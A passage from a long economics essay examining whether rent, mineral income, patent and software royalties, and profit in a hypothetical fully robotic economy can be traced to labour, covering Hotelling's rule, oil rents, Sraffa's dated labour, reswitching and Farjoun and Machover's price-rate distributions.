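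Other economists keep the idea of absolute rent but drop the limit on it. In *Is Marx's absolute rent due to a monopoly price?*, Fratini (2018) distinguishes absolute rent from rent due to a monopoly price by asking whether the obstacle to growing more can be removed. The rent is absolute if it can, as when an owner holds back usable land, and comes from a monopoly price if it can't, as with a vineyard whose wine no other soil can produce. In *Some remarks on the classical theory of rent*, Fratini (2008) had argued that Ricardo had theoretical reasons for excluding absolute rent, and that Sraffa's theory of distribution removed them. Murray suggests that those reasons came from Ricardo's need for rent-free land to keep the price of corn in line with labour. Sraffa's prices do not depend on labour, so his equations can include a charge for using the worst land as another term.

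Basu's 2018 model moves partly in the same direction. It no longer requires farming to be labour-intensive, and it lets demand help set the price of corn. Basu still calls rent a portion of surplus value and assumes that nobody can produce anything without labour, but his formula does not need that assumption. For field A, when C is in use, the formula gives 100 × (50% − 20%) = 30, which is the rent that the robot owners pay.

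## Income from minerals and other assets nobody made

A field that can grow corn every year and a copper deposit that yields its ore only once are both unproduced assets, meaning property that no labour made. Machover noted that such assets have a price but no labour content. His price rate divides price by hours of labour, so it is undefined for them, and he looks for a link between price and labour only among things that people produce.

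In the first volume of *Capital*, Marx wrote that uncultivated land can have a price without having any value, and that such a price may conceal a real value relation. On his account, the buyer of land pays for a claim on income that workers produce. The price of a mineral deposit therefore does not refute him by itself, and the dispute is about where the owner's income from the deposit comes from.

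### How a deposit gets its price

Suppose a mining company pays the owner of a deposit a royalty of €5 million a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Anyone with €100 million could earn the same €5 million by lending it, so nobody would pay more than €100 million for the deposit and the owner would not sell it for less. The price, which economists call capitalised rent, equals the yearly income divided by the interest rate. If the rate fell to 4 per cent, the price would rise to €125 million, although the ore, the royalty and the work at the mine had not changed. Marx explained the price of land in the same way. At 5 per cent interest, land that brings in £200 a year sells for £4,000.

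The calculation assumes that the royalty lasts forever. If the ore runs out after ten years, the deposit is worth much less (in millions of euros):

5/1.05 + 5/1.05² + … + 5/1.05¹⁰ = 38.6

An owner who spends the whole royalty every year has nothing left when the mine closes. Of the first year's royalty, €1.9 million is a 5 per cent return on €38.6 million, and the other €3.1 million is payment for the part of the deposit given up. An owner who spends €1.9 million a year and invests the rest at 5 per cent will have €38.6 million when the mine closes, and can go on spending the same amount indefinitely. Countries face the same choice. According to the World Bank's notes on its rent data, which Our World in Data (2026) reproduces, countries that consume the income from their minerals are in effect borrowing against their future.

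None of this arithmetic involves labour. In a workerless economy like Steedman's, owners could compare the mineral deposit with an investment in machines instead of loans, using the rate of profit rather than the rate of interest.

### Hotelling's rule

The owner of a deposit also has to decide when to sell the ore, a choice the American economist Harold Hotelling analysed in 1931. Suppose the margin between the price of a tonne and the cost of extracting it is €50 this year, and the interest rate is 4 per cent. An owner who extracts the tonne now and lends the €50 will have €52 next year. If owners expected a margin of only €51 next year, they would extract more now. That would lower this year's price and raise next year's, because less ore would be left. If they expected €54, they would hold ore back. They will keep to their plans only if they expect €52, so the margin has to rise at the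 rate of interest. Gaudet describes ore in the ground as an asset like any other, which has to earn just enough for its owners to be willing to keep it.

If extraction costs €20 a tonne, the price rises from €70 to €72 in the first year, or by 2.9 per cent. After ten years, the margin is €74 and the price is €94. Today's margin of €50 depends on when the ore runs out and what the substitute costs. If the ore runs out in ten years and a substitute costing €94 then replaces it, the margin on the last tonne is €74, which is worth €50 today. If the substitute cost only €57 and the ore still lasted ten years, the margin on the last tonne would be €37 and today's margin would be €25. Robots that made substitutes cheaper would therefore reduce mine owners' income.

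Actual prices have not followed the rule. Its simplest form leaves out extraction costs and predicts that the price itself will rise at the rate of interest. Kronenberg (2008) calls this form "clearly refuted" by the evidence. Tests on copper, lead, iron, zinc and petroleum generally gave poor support too.

A falling price can still be consistent with the fuller rule. If better equipment cut the cost of extraction from €20 to €15 while the margin rose from €50 to €52, the price would fall from €70 to €67. *On the empirical significance of the Hotelling rule* (Livernois, 2009) finds that the later versions keep the essential idea that the price reflects both the cost of extraction and a scarcity rent. But this rent may be small. Rob Hart and Daniel Spiro conclude in a 2011 paper that scarcity rents have been a marginal part of oil and coal prices, according to the abstract reprinted in Knowledge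 Problem's *Hotelling Takedown*. Some historians of economics want to start again from a different version of the rule that fits geology better, according to CNRS's *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool*. Hotelling's reasoning seems to explain well why an owner would want payment for ore that can be sold only once, but it is a poor guide to the size of that payment.

### Scarce oil and cheap oil

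If scarcity explains little of the price of oil, most of what producers earn above their costs probably comes from the low costs of the best fields. Suppose that oil sells for $70 a barrel, and that producing a barrel costs $62 at the costliest field in use, including an ordinary profit, and $10 at a desert field. The owner of the costliest field receives a scarcity royalty of $8 a barrel. Ricardo's worst land earns no rent because this year's harvest does not reduce next year's, whereas oil sold this year cannot be sold later. The owner of the desert field receives the same $8 plus a differential rent of $52.

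If the $8 grows by 4 per cent in a year, the price rises by 32 cents, which is enough to compensate the owner of the costliest field for waiting. The owner of the desert field could sell the barrel now, lend the $60 and earn $2.40 over the same year, so that owner should pump as fast as the wells allow.

Governments hold oil back. The Saudi government sets the country's maximum production of crude, according to Aramco's *Annual Report 2025*. The Belgian Marxist economist Ernest Mandel writes in *Karl Marx* that OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states, raised the price tenfold in the 1970s. The most expensive fields then determined the price, and the owners of the cheapest wells in Arabia, Iran and Libya collected enormous differential rents. Some of this income resembles the absolute rent Marx described in farming, since it depends on the power to keep usable oil off the market.

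### Countries and companies that live on deposits

The World Bank estimates a country's resource rents by subtracting the average cost of extraction from the price and multiplying the difference by the quantity extracted. According to FERDI's *Total natural resources rents (% of GDP)*, the costs include a normal return on capital, so the rent comes on top of ordinary profit. The estimates do not separate scarcity royalties from differential rent or from the effect of holding oil back. The latest figures are for 2021. The figures below come from the country ranking *Oil revenue* and PaintMaps' *Mineral rents (% of GDP) (World)*.

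| Country | Oil rents, % of GDP | Country | Mineral rents, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 56.4 | DR Congo | 28.8 |
| Iraq | 42.8 | Zambia | 28.2 |
| Republic of the Congo | 34.4 | Mongolia | 26.6 |
| Angola | 28.3 | Chile | 16.2 |

Oil rents were 23.7 per cent of GDP in Saudi Arabia and 0.6 per cent in the United States, compared with an average of 2.7 per cent across 181 countries. A high figure can mean that a country has little other income, rather than a lot of oil. Van Teutem (2025) points out in *Oil is a major source of income for eight African countries* that Nigeria is Africa's largest producer, but its oil rents were only 6.2 per cent of GDP.

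In 2025 the Saudi state oil company Aramco earned $187.4 billion before income taxes and $93.4 billion after them. Aramco's *Sustainability Report 2025* gives 76,664 employees in Saudi Arabia and another 7,777 who worked for contractors, but this headcount may leave out staff of subsidiaries whose profits are included, so pay is a better comparison. The whole group spent $19 billion on its employees and earned almost $10 before taxes for every dollar of that. If Aramco's own workers had produced all of this profit as surplus value, their rate of surplus value would be about 990 per cent, against 100 per cent in Marx's usual examples. The profit is also too large to be an ordinary return on equipment, since 10 per cent on the $541 billion of capital employed would be only $54 billion.

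Aramco's income can also rise when it produces less. In the third quarter of 2026 it produced 11 million barrels of oil equivalent a day, down from an average of 12.9 million in 2025. Its profit, adjusted for one-off items, was $31.2 billion (Aramco, 2026), up from a quarterly average of about $26 billion in 2025. It still had around 76,000 employees. Presumably a worldwide energy shortage had raised prices. A change in the work people did at Aramco is unlikely to explain the higher profit, but a Marxist could say that higher oil prices gave the company a larger share of surplus value produced elsewhere.

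### The people still at the mine

Mines with driverless trucks still employ many people. At Greater Nammuldi, Rio Tinto's iron ore mine in Western Australia, more than 50 trucks drive themselves, but about 400 workers are on site at any one time, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. Controllers in Perth, 1,500 kilometres away, each watch about 25 trucks. Another mining company, BHP, told staff at its Mining Area C in August 2026 that it would cut jobs as driverless trucks arrived. Rauso, in *BHP to sack workers at massive Mining Area C mine*, reports industry estimates that up to about 10 per cent of the 1,596 jobs will go, which would leave more than 1,400.

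Driving is unusually easy to automate in a mine because trucks repeat the same routes in a closed area. More than 3,800 driverless haul trucks were working in surface mines worldwide in 2025, according to Evans's *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. Blasting and maintenance are less predictable, and one researcher Evans interviewed expects underground mines to stay only partly automated for the foreseeable future.

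Other people supply and support these operations. Caterpillar and Komatsu build most of the driverless trucks, and pilots, cooks and cleaners serve the workers who fly in. Aramco has 3,582 active suppliers. No existing mine or oilfield is therefore an example of full automation, and neither is the Fanuc plant.

But upstream labour does not explain the rent in any simple way. Aramco pays its suppliers before it counts its profit, so their workers' wages and their owners' profits are already among its costs. If robots replaced the suppliers' workers and the price of the equipment stayed the same, Aramco's accounts would not change. One could still argue that the rent is surplus labour from elsewhere in the world economy, which raises the general question of whether tracing income back to labour proves anything.

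### Do workers in importing countries pay for the oil?

Marxists usually look for that surplus labour in the importing countries. Mandel denies that mineral deposits create value. He holds that a lasting monopoly profit comes out of the total profits of the capitalist class, which in his theory come from workers. On this view, Saudi Arabia's oil income is surplus value from the countries that buy the oil.

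This is partly right as a description of present trade. Suppose that 100 barrels of oil contain 10 hours of labour and sell for €6,000. At the €60 per hour in Machover's example, that money buys a mix of other goods containing about 100 hours of labour, so the exporter trades 10 hours for about 100. People in oil-exporting countries live partly on cars, food and medicines that other people worked to make.

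To test whether the income depends on that work, we can suppose that the importers are automated as well, so that robots do all the work in both countries. Each year the importers' robots use up 100 machines and 100 barrels of oil to make 240 machines. The exporter's robots use up 10 machines to pump the oil. The importers could also make synthetic fuel, which uses up 0.4 machines a barrel. A deposit that anyone could use would earn no rent, but a country that owns the wells can raise the price of oil until it costs the importers as much as synthetic fuel.

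| (in machines) | Anyone can use the wells | The exporter owns the wells |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a barrel | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Rate of profit | 100% | 50% |
| Importers' profit | 120 | 80 |
| Profit on pumping | 10 | 5 |
| Rent | 0 | 45 |
| Total surplus | 130 | 130 |

In the right-hand column, the importers advance 100 machines and oil worth 60 machines, and earn 50 per cent on the 160. Pumping the oil costs 10 machines and must earn a profit of 5, so the remaining 45 of the 60 that the importers pay is rent. The physical surplus is the same in both columns, so the rent comes entirely out of the profits of robot owners.

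Under full automation, the exporter's income therefore still comes at the importers' expense, but it can't come from their workers, because the importers have none. Marxists can reply, as Heteconomist does about the robot economy, that the exporter's 45 machines have no value, but the exporter still receives them every year, at least until the oil runs out.

In the example, the income depends on the importers having a surplus to pay with and no cheaper source of fuel, and on the exporter being able to keep them off the wells. If importers invented a synthetic fuel that used up only 0.1 machines a barrel, the rent would disappear.

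### Patents, licences and software

Oil owners exclude others from something that is physically limited, but some assets are scarce only because people are excluded from them. If a city allows only 100 taxis, each may earn €5,000 a year more than its costs. At 5 per cent interest, a licence is then worth €100,000, whether a person or a robot drives the taxi. If the city issued licences to everyone who asked, they would be worth nothing, although each taxi would be just as useful.

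A patent is a right to stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years. If it brings in €5 million a year for the full term, it is worth €62 million, discounted at 5 per cent. A royalty that paid the same amount forever would be worth €100 million. Like the income from a mine, the income from a patent eventually ends, but on a date set by law. Mandel extends Marx's theory of rent to such cases, and calls the extra profit from controlling a new technology "technological rent". He expects new products and substitutes to wear down every monopoly in the long run. This seems right for most patents, though owners can replace old patents with new ones.

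The price of software can be far out of proportion to the labour that went into it. Suppose that a program took 10,000 hours to write and sells a million copies at €50 each. That is 36 seconds of work per copy, but at €60 per hour, €50 would pay for 50 minutes. One more copy takes practically no labour. The price stays at €50 because the law forbids buyers to make copies for their friends. If copyright ended, copies would cost almost nothing, and fewer people might write programs. If robots wrote the programs, their owners could still charge for copies for as long as courts enforced the ban.

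### Where past labour comes in

People did write the program, and people built the wells, roads and pipelines that bring oil to market. If a mine with its shafts and roads sells for €100 million, and rebuilding the shafts and roads would cost €60 million, the labour theory can treat that €60 million as the price of past labour, as it does with any machine. The remaining €40 million is the price of the ore in the ground, which no one made.

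Past labour has a stronger claim to be the source of the ore's value than it first seems, because somebody had to find the ore. If an exploration company has to search ten places on average, at €4 million each, to find one such deposit, it spends €40 million to find ore worth €40 million. If deposits were worth more than they cost to find, companies would search more until the price of new deposits fell or searching became more expensive. The price of a typical new deposit would then match the cost of finding it, much of which is labour. The same argument applies to drug patents, where one success has to pay for many failures.

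This reasoning works for deposits that further searching can match, but not for exceptional ones, because no amount of exploration is likely to turn up many more fields as large and cheap to exploit as Saudi Arabia's. The reasoning also gives labour no special role. If robots did the searching at the same cost, the typical new deposit would still sell for €40 million, and neither the ore nor the search would contain any labour.

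## Is it circular to trace all profit back to labour?

Even if robots found and mined the copper, a Marxist could argue that the mine owner's rent still comes from labour. Buyers pay the rent out of their wages or profits, and on this view wages are payment for labour and profits are unpaid labour. One can make the same argument about any income from property, which should make us suspicious of it.

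### Following the money

Tracing profit back to labour through the buyer's income is circular if the buyer lives on profit or rent, because it requires assuming that profit and rent come from labour, which is the point in dispute. No assumption about profit is needed if the buyer lives on wages. *Capital Vol. III Part VII* sets profit plus rent equal to total surplus labour, but that equation is a premise of the argument here and can't be used as evidence for it.

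A defender could try to do without the premise by tracing further. Suppose the mine owner receives €100 in rent, and wage-earners make 60 per cent of all final purchases in the economy while owners make the other 40 per cent. Then €60 of the rent comes out of wages. The other €40 comes from owners, who got it from their own customers, and 60 per cent of that, or €24, again comes out of wages. Continuing in this way gives

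60 + 24 + 9.6 + … = 100

so the whole rent seems to come from workers. But the wage-earners got their money from employers, who got it from customers. If we stop the trace at owners and carry on past workers, we get

40 + 24 + 14.4 + … = 100

and the whole rent comes from owners. The answer depends entirely on where we decide to stop. In a workerless economy the first trace never ends, because the owner of field A collects rent from robot owners, who have no wage-earning customers.

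Another way to look for labour behind profit is to see what happens when the labour is removed. Noahpinion's *Is the Labor Theory of Value useful at all?* cites a 2019 study by Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who used tax data on 11 million firms and their owners. When an owner retired or died early, the business's profit fell by three-quarters. This is good evidence that much of what the tax system counts as profit is pay for the owner's work, skill and contacts. It is weaker evidence about the rest of profit, or about employees. As the electricity example showed, profit can depend on something that is not its source.

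### When a circle is harmless

Marx accused Smith of circular reasoning as well. According to the commentary *Theories of Surplus Value, Part I, Chapter 3* (2017), Smith explained the natural wage by the price of the goods a worker needs, and at first explained the price of those goods by the labour needed to produce them. He then switched to explaining prices by wages, profit and rent. This made the wage and the price of food depend on each other, which Marx called a "vicious circle".

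Quantities can depend on each other without any error, though. The labour content of corn depends on the labour content of seed, which is also corn. If a unit of corn takes half a unit of seed and one hour of labour, its labour content is given by x = 0.5x + 1, which has exactly one solution. Smith's circularity is likewise a problem only when we don't know the relevant quantities. Suppose a worker in the same corn economy receives 0.25 units an hour, paid after the harvest. Half of each unit then replaces the seed, a quarter goes to the worker, and the remaining quarter is a profit of 50 per cent on the seed.

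More data would not fix the argument that traces all profit back to labour, because nobody would accept one of its premises without already accepting its conclusion.

### A source fixed by definition

If profit is defined as surplus labour, no counterexample is possible, because income from any other source does not count as profit. Wright calls this reply "dogmatic". In *Karl Marx and the Close of His System* (1896), the Austrian economist Eugen Böhm-Bawerk thought that the opening argument of *Capital* had the same fault. Marx reasoned that two goods that exchange for each other must contain an equal amount of something. He set aside their usefulness and concluded that the only property left was that labour had produced them.

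Böhm-Bawerk objected that Marx had started by considering only products of labour, although people also buy and sell soil, standing timber, coal beds and oil springs. He compared Marx to a man who wants to draw a white ball from an urn and so puts in only white balls. He added that exchangeable goods have other things in common, such as being scarce relative to demand.

The Austrian Marxist Rudolf Hilferding, in *Böhm-Bawerk's Criticism of Marx* (1904), replied that Marx was looking for what connects people, not for a property of objects. In a society of separate producers, people depend on one another's work but meet only through exchange, so labour connects them. Hilferding also argued that the productivity of labour can explain why an economy changes, whereas natural conditions cannot, because they are given. His reply answers the charge of trickery by giving a reason for choosing labour,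 but the reason holds only where people work for one another, and the owners in a workerless economy do not.

Another defence is that we should judge a definition by what it helps to predict. Labour content is useful for predicting employment. Zachariah and Cockshott point out that multiplying a good's labour content by the final demand for it gives the hours of work the economy needs to supply it. If demand for corn grows by 3 per cent a year and its labour content falls by 5 per cent, the work required falls by about 2 per cent. Labour content does badly at predicting owners' incomes, since it either implies that the owners in Steedman's workerless economy receive nothing or gives no prediction of what they receive.

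Labour content does not depend on prices, however, so using it to explain prices need not be circular. Zachariah and Cockshott derive labour content by looking for values at which replacing the workers' consumption takes up the same share of every good's value. In their example economy of iron, corn and sugar, this share is 33 per cent, and only labour contents, in whatever unit, make it equal for all goods. The calculation uses only physical inputs, hours of work and what workers consume. Studies of real economies use data recorded in money, so they face a separate charge of correlating prices with prices.

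But this derivation includes labour from the start, because it assumes a workforce that consumes part of the output. For full automation, Zachariah and Cockshott count robot-hours instead and describe the humans as "idlers depending on the surplus labour of others". On this wording, all income would still come from labour, but only because "labour" now includes what robots do.

### Work that counts only if it sells

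Marx counted only "socially necessary" labour, the time a good takes to make with normal methods and average skill and effort, so a slow worker's product is worth no more than a fast worker's. In Noahpinion's example, Saburo needs 150 hours to make a sword and Jiro needs 100. If they are the only two swordsmiths and each makes one, the socially necessary time is 125 hours per sword.

Spending 250 hours making wavy swords that nobody wants produces nothing of value. One can say that the hours were not socially necessary because the swords did not sell, but Noahpinion objects that this is circular. If a sword that took 125 hours sold for the price of 50 hours of work, we could say that only 50 of the hours counted. We could say the same at any price, so the labour theory of value would fit every price without explaining any of them.

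Cockshott, Cottrell and Valle Baeza (2014), in *The Empirics of the Labour Theory of Value*, use only the definition based on averages. Socially necessary time is an industry's total hours divided by its output, which statisticians can measure without knowing what sells. They add that competition pushes firms towards the average, because firms that use far more labour have higher costs and go out of business. On this definition, a wavy sword contains 125 hours of labour but sells for less than the theory predicts. The theory can still predict that swordsmiths will stop making wavy swords until the price of the remaining ones rises.

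The charge of circularity therefore holds against only one of the two versions of the theory, but Marxists do sometimes use that version. Hilferding wrote that calculating how much labour is socially necessary to make a good requires knowing how much of it society demands, and that the calculation can only be made through competition. If so, nobody can know the labour content of a good before it has a price.

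### The sculptor and the stone-breaker

The product of a sculptor's day of work may sell for as much as the product of five days of stone-breaking. Marx explained this by saying that skilled labour counts as multiplied simple labour, and that a social process the producers are unaware of sets the multiple. Böhm-Bawerk concluded that this process is the exchange of statuettes for stones. So a day of sculpture exchanges for five days of stone-breaking because it counts as five days of simple labour, and it counts as five days because the products exchange at that ratio. The same explanation would fit a ratio of three to one.

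Using wages to fix the multiple does not help much. Cockshott and colleagues, who defend the labour theory, see a "strong whiff of circularity" in it, because it rules out asking whether wage differences reflect differences in the value that workers add. Hilferding also rejected it. A high wage may reflect what it costs to train and keep a skilled worker, but it does not show how much value the worker adds unless we also know how much of the working day is unpaid.

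Hilferding's alternative was to treat skill as stored labour. Training a sculptor takes work by the sculptor and by teachers, and this work later passes into the statuettes. He compared this to ten batteries charging a single larger one. Cockshott and colleagues similarly treat skill like a machine that gradually passes on its labour content as it wears out. This avoids the circularity, because one can count hours of training without looking at wages or prices.

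Counting training time gives multiples that are too small, however. Suppose a surgeon trains for ten years, which takes another five years of teachers' work, and then practises for 35 years. Each hour of surgery carries 15/35 of an hour of training and teaching, so it counts as 1.43 hours of simple labour. For it to count as five hours, the training and teaching would have to take 140 years. Böhm-Bawerk made a similar calculation in which a sculptor would have to study for 40 years to work for ten. Counting training time therefore gives the theory an independent multiple, but something else, such as rent on rare talent, must explain much of the gap in pay or prices.

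Hilferding also argued that the multiple doesn't matter much, because the theory is about changes in prices rather than their level. If sculptors become twice as productive, statuettes halve in price relative to stones, whether a day of sculpture counts as four days or six. That seems right if other costs fall in proportion, but any theory that relates prices to costs predicts the same, including one about robot sculptors. Like Wright's theory of changes in profit, Hilferding's argument doesn't explain why profit exists.

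### Machines made by earlier machines

Perhaps labour is the source of what machines yield because people made the machines. Wright answered that earlier machines helped to make them. Sraffa found a way to trace this regress exactly, which he called reduction to dated quantities of labour.

In the corn economy, suppose again that wages come after the harvest. With p for the price of corn, w for the hourly wage and r for the rate of profit,

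p = w + 0.5(1 + r)p

The last term is the cost of the seed with profit on it. The seed is corn from the previous season, so we can replace its price with the same formula, and then do the same for the seed behind that seed:

p = w + 0.5(1 + r)w + 0.25(1 + r)²w + … + remainder

The price is now a sum of wages for work done this season, last season and so on, each with compound profit for the time since. The remainder is the price of the tiny amount of seed still unexplained, with all the profit that has built up on it. *Notes on Sraffa's Production, Chapter 6* (2013) explains that one can make this remainder as small as one likes by going far enough back, provided the rate of profit is below its maximum. How far back depends on how close to the maximum it is:

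| Hourly wage (units of corn) | Rate of profit | Remainder after 10 steps (% of price) | Remainder after 100 steps (% of price) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 59.9 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

In the first three rows the goods disappear, leaving only wages and profit on wages. This does not prove that labour accounts for the whole price. At a profit rate of 50 per cent, the two hours of labour in a unit of corn cost only 0.5 units in wages. The other half of the price is profit that has built up on those wages, and calculating it requires knowing the rate of profit first. The reduction therefore shows how profit enters a price, but not where profit comes from.

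With no labour, the wage term is zero at every date. The seed costs 0.5p and the rate of profit is 100 per cent, so the seed plus profit is worth p. Going back another season leaves a quarter of a unit of seed with two seasons' profit on it, which is also worth p. The remainder equals the whole price however far back one goes. The same happens in the last row of the table, where people work but receive nothing.

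The *Notes* object that going back for ever would take us to a time before humans, who must have begun by making simple tools with labour alone. But each step back in Sraffa's dating represents what would be needed to reproduce the inputs with today's methods, not how they were made in the past. If today's methods use no labour, no step contains any.

Tracing machines back through the machines that made them could end with people, but it would not explain much about present income. Suppose the first 100 robots took a million hours of work to make, and that each robot builds two new ones without human help, then wears out after a year. After 20 years there are about 105 million robots, each containing 34 seconds of the original labour. After another ten years, each contains a thirtieth of a second. Owners still end each year with two robots for every one they started with, as they did in the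 first year. The people who built the first robots were necessary, but we can no longer infer anything about the size of the yearly surplus from the amount of work they did.

### The matching charge against capital

Mainstream economists have a circularity problem too. In traditional neoclassical theory, the rate of profit depends on how much capital an economy has and how much output another unit of capital would add. Because an economy's capital consists of thousands of different machines, the theory needs a common unit to measure it.

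Petri (2025), in *The Cambridge Critique and Professor Schefold*, explains why capital has to be measured by its money value. If two fields of equal quality earn rents of €1,000 and €2,000, the second must be twice as large. Similarly, if one machine earns twice the net income of another, and both incomes are payments for "capital", the first must contain twice as much capital. Competition gives both owners the same rate of return, so the machine that earns twice as much is also worth twice as much.

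But the value of machines depends on the rate of profit. In Steedman's economy, the same software and hardware are worth 3.75 units of the consumer good when the rate of profit is 13.3 per cent, but only 3.15 when it is 31.7 per cent. The quantity of capital, measured by value, falls without any change to the machines.

The economist Joan Robinson and her colleagues in Cambridge, England, made this point against economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), especially Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow. In Backhouse's (2014) summary, the K in the MIT economists' equations could not be both the physical stock of machines and the value on which owners calculate their profit. Sraffa asked what use a quantity of capital is if it depends on the rate of interest, a question described as the key one in a University of Copenhagen lecture note (2025).

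Sraffa used dated labour to show why capital cannot be measured by how long production ties up labour, an older idea that Böhm-Bawerk had helped to develop. He compared two products that differ only in their timing, like wine ageing in a cellar and a chest made of old oak. The wine contains 20 extra units of labour from eight years ago, while the chest contains 19 from this year and one from 25 years ago. The extra labour in the wine is much older on average, so by the older idea a higher rate of profit should steadily raise the price of wine relative to the chest. Instead, the relative price of wine rises until the rate of profit reaches 9 per cent, falls between 9 and 22 per cent, and rises again up to the maximum rate of 25 per cent.

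The same effect can make firms switch methods in an unexpected way. Suppose there are two ways to make a good. Method A takes 7 hours of labour two years before the sale. Method B takes 2 hours three years before and 6 hours one year before. With a wage of €1 an hour, the costs including interest are:

| Interest rate | Cost with method A | Cost with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €7.00 | €8.00 |
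| 50% | €15.75 | €15.75 |
| 75% | €21.44 | €21.22 |
| 100% | €28.00 | €28.00 |
| 150% | €43.75 | €46.25 |

Firms use A when the interest rate is below 50 per cent, B when it is between 50 and 100 per cent, and A again when it is above 100 per cent. Economists call this reswitching. If a lower interest rate always led firms to use more capital, B would have to use more capital than A at one switch and less at the other.

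Neoclassical economists at first doubted that this could happen in a whole economy. Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, then conceded that it could. He wrote that the story that lower interest rates lead to more mechanised production, which he traced to Böhm-Bawerk among others, "cannot be universally valid" (quoted in Mises Daily). The Mises Daily article defends the Austrian theory of capital and denies that reswitching refutes it.

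Economists still disagree about how much damage this does. The economist Bertram Schefold argues that reswitching is so rare that applied economists can ignore it. Petri answers that nobody can list all the methods firms could have used but didn't, so the evidence of rarity is poor. Both accept that the theory needs a given quantity of capital and that no such quantity exists independently of prices. Petri seems right on the logic, since even one possible case is a problem for a theory meant to hold in general. Schefold's evidence matters more for judging how misleading an approximate measure of capital would be in practice.

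Modern neoclassical theory can avoid the problem by listing every type of machine separately, with its own quantity and price. It then needs no total for capital, although Petri thinks this version has other weaknesses. Some growth models also avoid the problem by assuming that machines and consumer goods are the same good, just as corn can be eaten or planted as seed, so comparing them requires no price.

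Marxists have often welcomed the Cambridge argument, but it does not support tracing profit back to labour, and it is less of a problem for profit in an economy without workers. In Steedman's economy with workers, the equations allow a different rate of profit for each possible wage, and a theory has to explain which rate occurs. A theory that relies on the value of capital cannot do this, because that value changes with the rate. Without workers there is no wage to set, and the physical inputs and outputs allow only one rate, 31.7 per cent.

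## Why prices might follow labour time on average

Steedman's and Bortkiewicz's calculations both assume that every industry earns the same rate of profit and that every good has one price. The mathematicians Emmanuel Farjoun and Moshé Machover rejected both assumptions in *Laws of Chaos* (1983). They argued that prices and rates of profit always vary, so economists should study how widely they vary and around what average. They claimed that, on this approach, prices follow labour time only approximately and only for large mixtures of goods.

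### No single rate of profit

Farjoun and Machover (2012) compare economists with the physicist James Joule in *Probabilidad, economia y la teoria del valor trabajo*, a Spanish translation of an article about their book. In 1848 Joule calculated the speed of hydrogen molecules from the pressure of the gas, assuming that they all move equally fast. He arrived at about 1,846 metres per second at the freezing point of water. In fact, some molecules barely move and others are much faster. Joule's figure is the square root of their average squared speed, which is higher than their average speed. If one molecule travels at 1 kilometre per second and another at 3, the average is 2, but Joule's method gives 2.24. About ten years later, James Clerk Maxwell asked instead what share of the molecules travels at each speed.

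Farjoun and Machover accept Steedman's algebra, but they think a uniform rate of profit is as imaginary as Joule's uniform speed. An equation that holds when all rates are equal need not hold between the averages of unequal ones. Competition also makes profit rates differ. As halfway to infinity's *Review of Farjoun & Machover's Laws of Chaos* explains, firms introduce new methods or cut prices to drive out rivals, so a uniform rate would not last even without outside disturbances.

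A sale can be treated as random even though it has causes. Someone who knew total output, the distribution of income and the average price of televisions still could not predict what one customer will pay for one television today. At the scale of the whole economy, that price is random in the same sense as the speed of one molecule in a gas.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *A Marxian Econophysics* (2011), agrees that rates of profit vary but points out that firms invest now for profits later. Competition should therefore equalise the rates that investors expect, while the rates they actually receive would still differ. If expected rates are equal, prices would presumably scatter around prices of production rather than labour content.

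### The price rate as a distribution

Farjoun and Machover connect prices directly to labour content through the price rate. In Machover's example, where workers add €240,000 to the price of a firm's materials in 4,000 hours, the price rate of €60 an hour also follows from wages. If the firm pays out half of the €240,000, its workers earn €30 an hour, and

price rate = average wage ÷ wage share = 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60

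This formula is useful because statisticians publish wages and the wage share, but nobody can observe labour content directly. Machover applies it to the whole economy, where €60 is an average and individual sales can differ from it.

We can treat the price rate as a random variable. Suppose we divide everything a country sells in a week into pieces that each contain one hour of labour and pick one at random. Its price rate is what it sold for. A pen that contains a tenth of an hour of labour and sells for €5 has a price rate of €50, and the same pen sold for €7 in another shop has a price rate of €70. Picking many pieces this way gives a distribution, which shows how often each price rate occurs.

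### How wages might limit the spread

Farjoun and Machover predicted the shape of this distribution before anyone had measured it. Cottrell and Cockshott give a simplified version of the derivation that measures prices in hourly wages. The steps are easier to follow in euros, assuming an average wage of €30 an hour.

Prices can be divided into wages and profits, as in Sraffa's reduction to dated labour. Farjoun and Machover believed that wages and profits are about equal in most capitalist countries. If so, the product of an hour of labour sells on average for twice the hourly wage, or €60 at a wage of €30.

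Many influences act on a price, and when many independent influences add up, the result usually follows a bell curve, as people's heights do. The standard deviation measures the curve's width, and about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average.

The last step uses the wages that firms pay along the whole supply chain. If a good sells for less than €30 per hour of labour, its price does not cover these wages, and somebody in the chain must be making a loss. Farjoun and Machover assumed that this happens in only one sale in a thousand. On a bell curve, roughly one value in a thousand lies more than three standard deviations below the average. The gap between the €60 average and €30 is therefore three standard deviations, so one standard deviation is €10. About two-thirds of all labour would sell for between €50 and €70 an hour.

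More generally, if e is total profit divided by total wages and w is the hourly wage, the average price rate is w(1 + e) and the standard deviation is at most we/3. Cockshott (2005), in *Information content of prices and values*, put e at 46 per cent for Britain in 1984. The formulas then predict an average of 1.46 hourly wages and a standard deviation of at most 0.153, and the measured standard deviation was about 0.151. The fit is close, but the British figures compare industry averages, which hide differences between individual sales, so the spread across individual sales was probably wider than the formula allows.

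The weak point of the derivation is its assumption that price rates follow a bell curve. Wages set a lower limit on price rates, but the upper limit comes only from the symmetry of the curve. If 90 per cent of labour sold at €45 an hour and 10 per cent at €195, the average would still be €60 and nothing would sell below €30, but the standard deviation would be €45. Very high price rates do occur. The program that took 36 seconds of work per copy and sold for €50 has a price rate of €5,000 an hour.

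The lower limit is not firm either, because wages differ. A good made entirely by people who earn €15 an hour could sell for €25 per hour of labour at a profit. Farjoun, Machover and Zachariah dropped the symmetrical curve in *How Labor Powers the Global Economy* (2022). According to Wright's review, *Understanding capitalist dynamics*, they argue that price rates are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution leaves more room for very high price rates, so it seems more realistic, but the simple calculation of the spread no longer applies.

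### Unequal profits and capital

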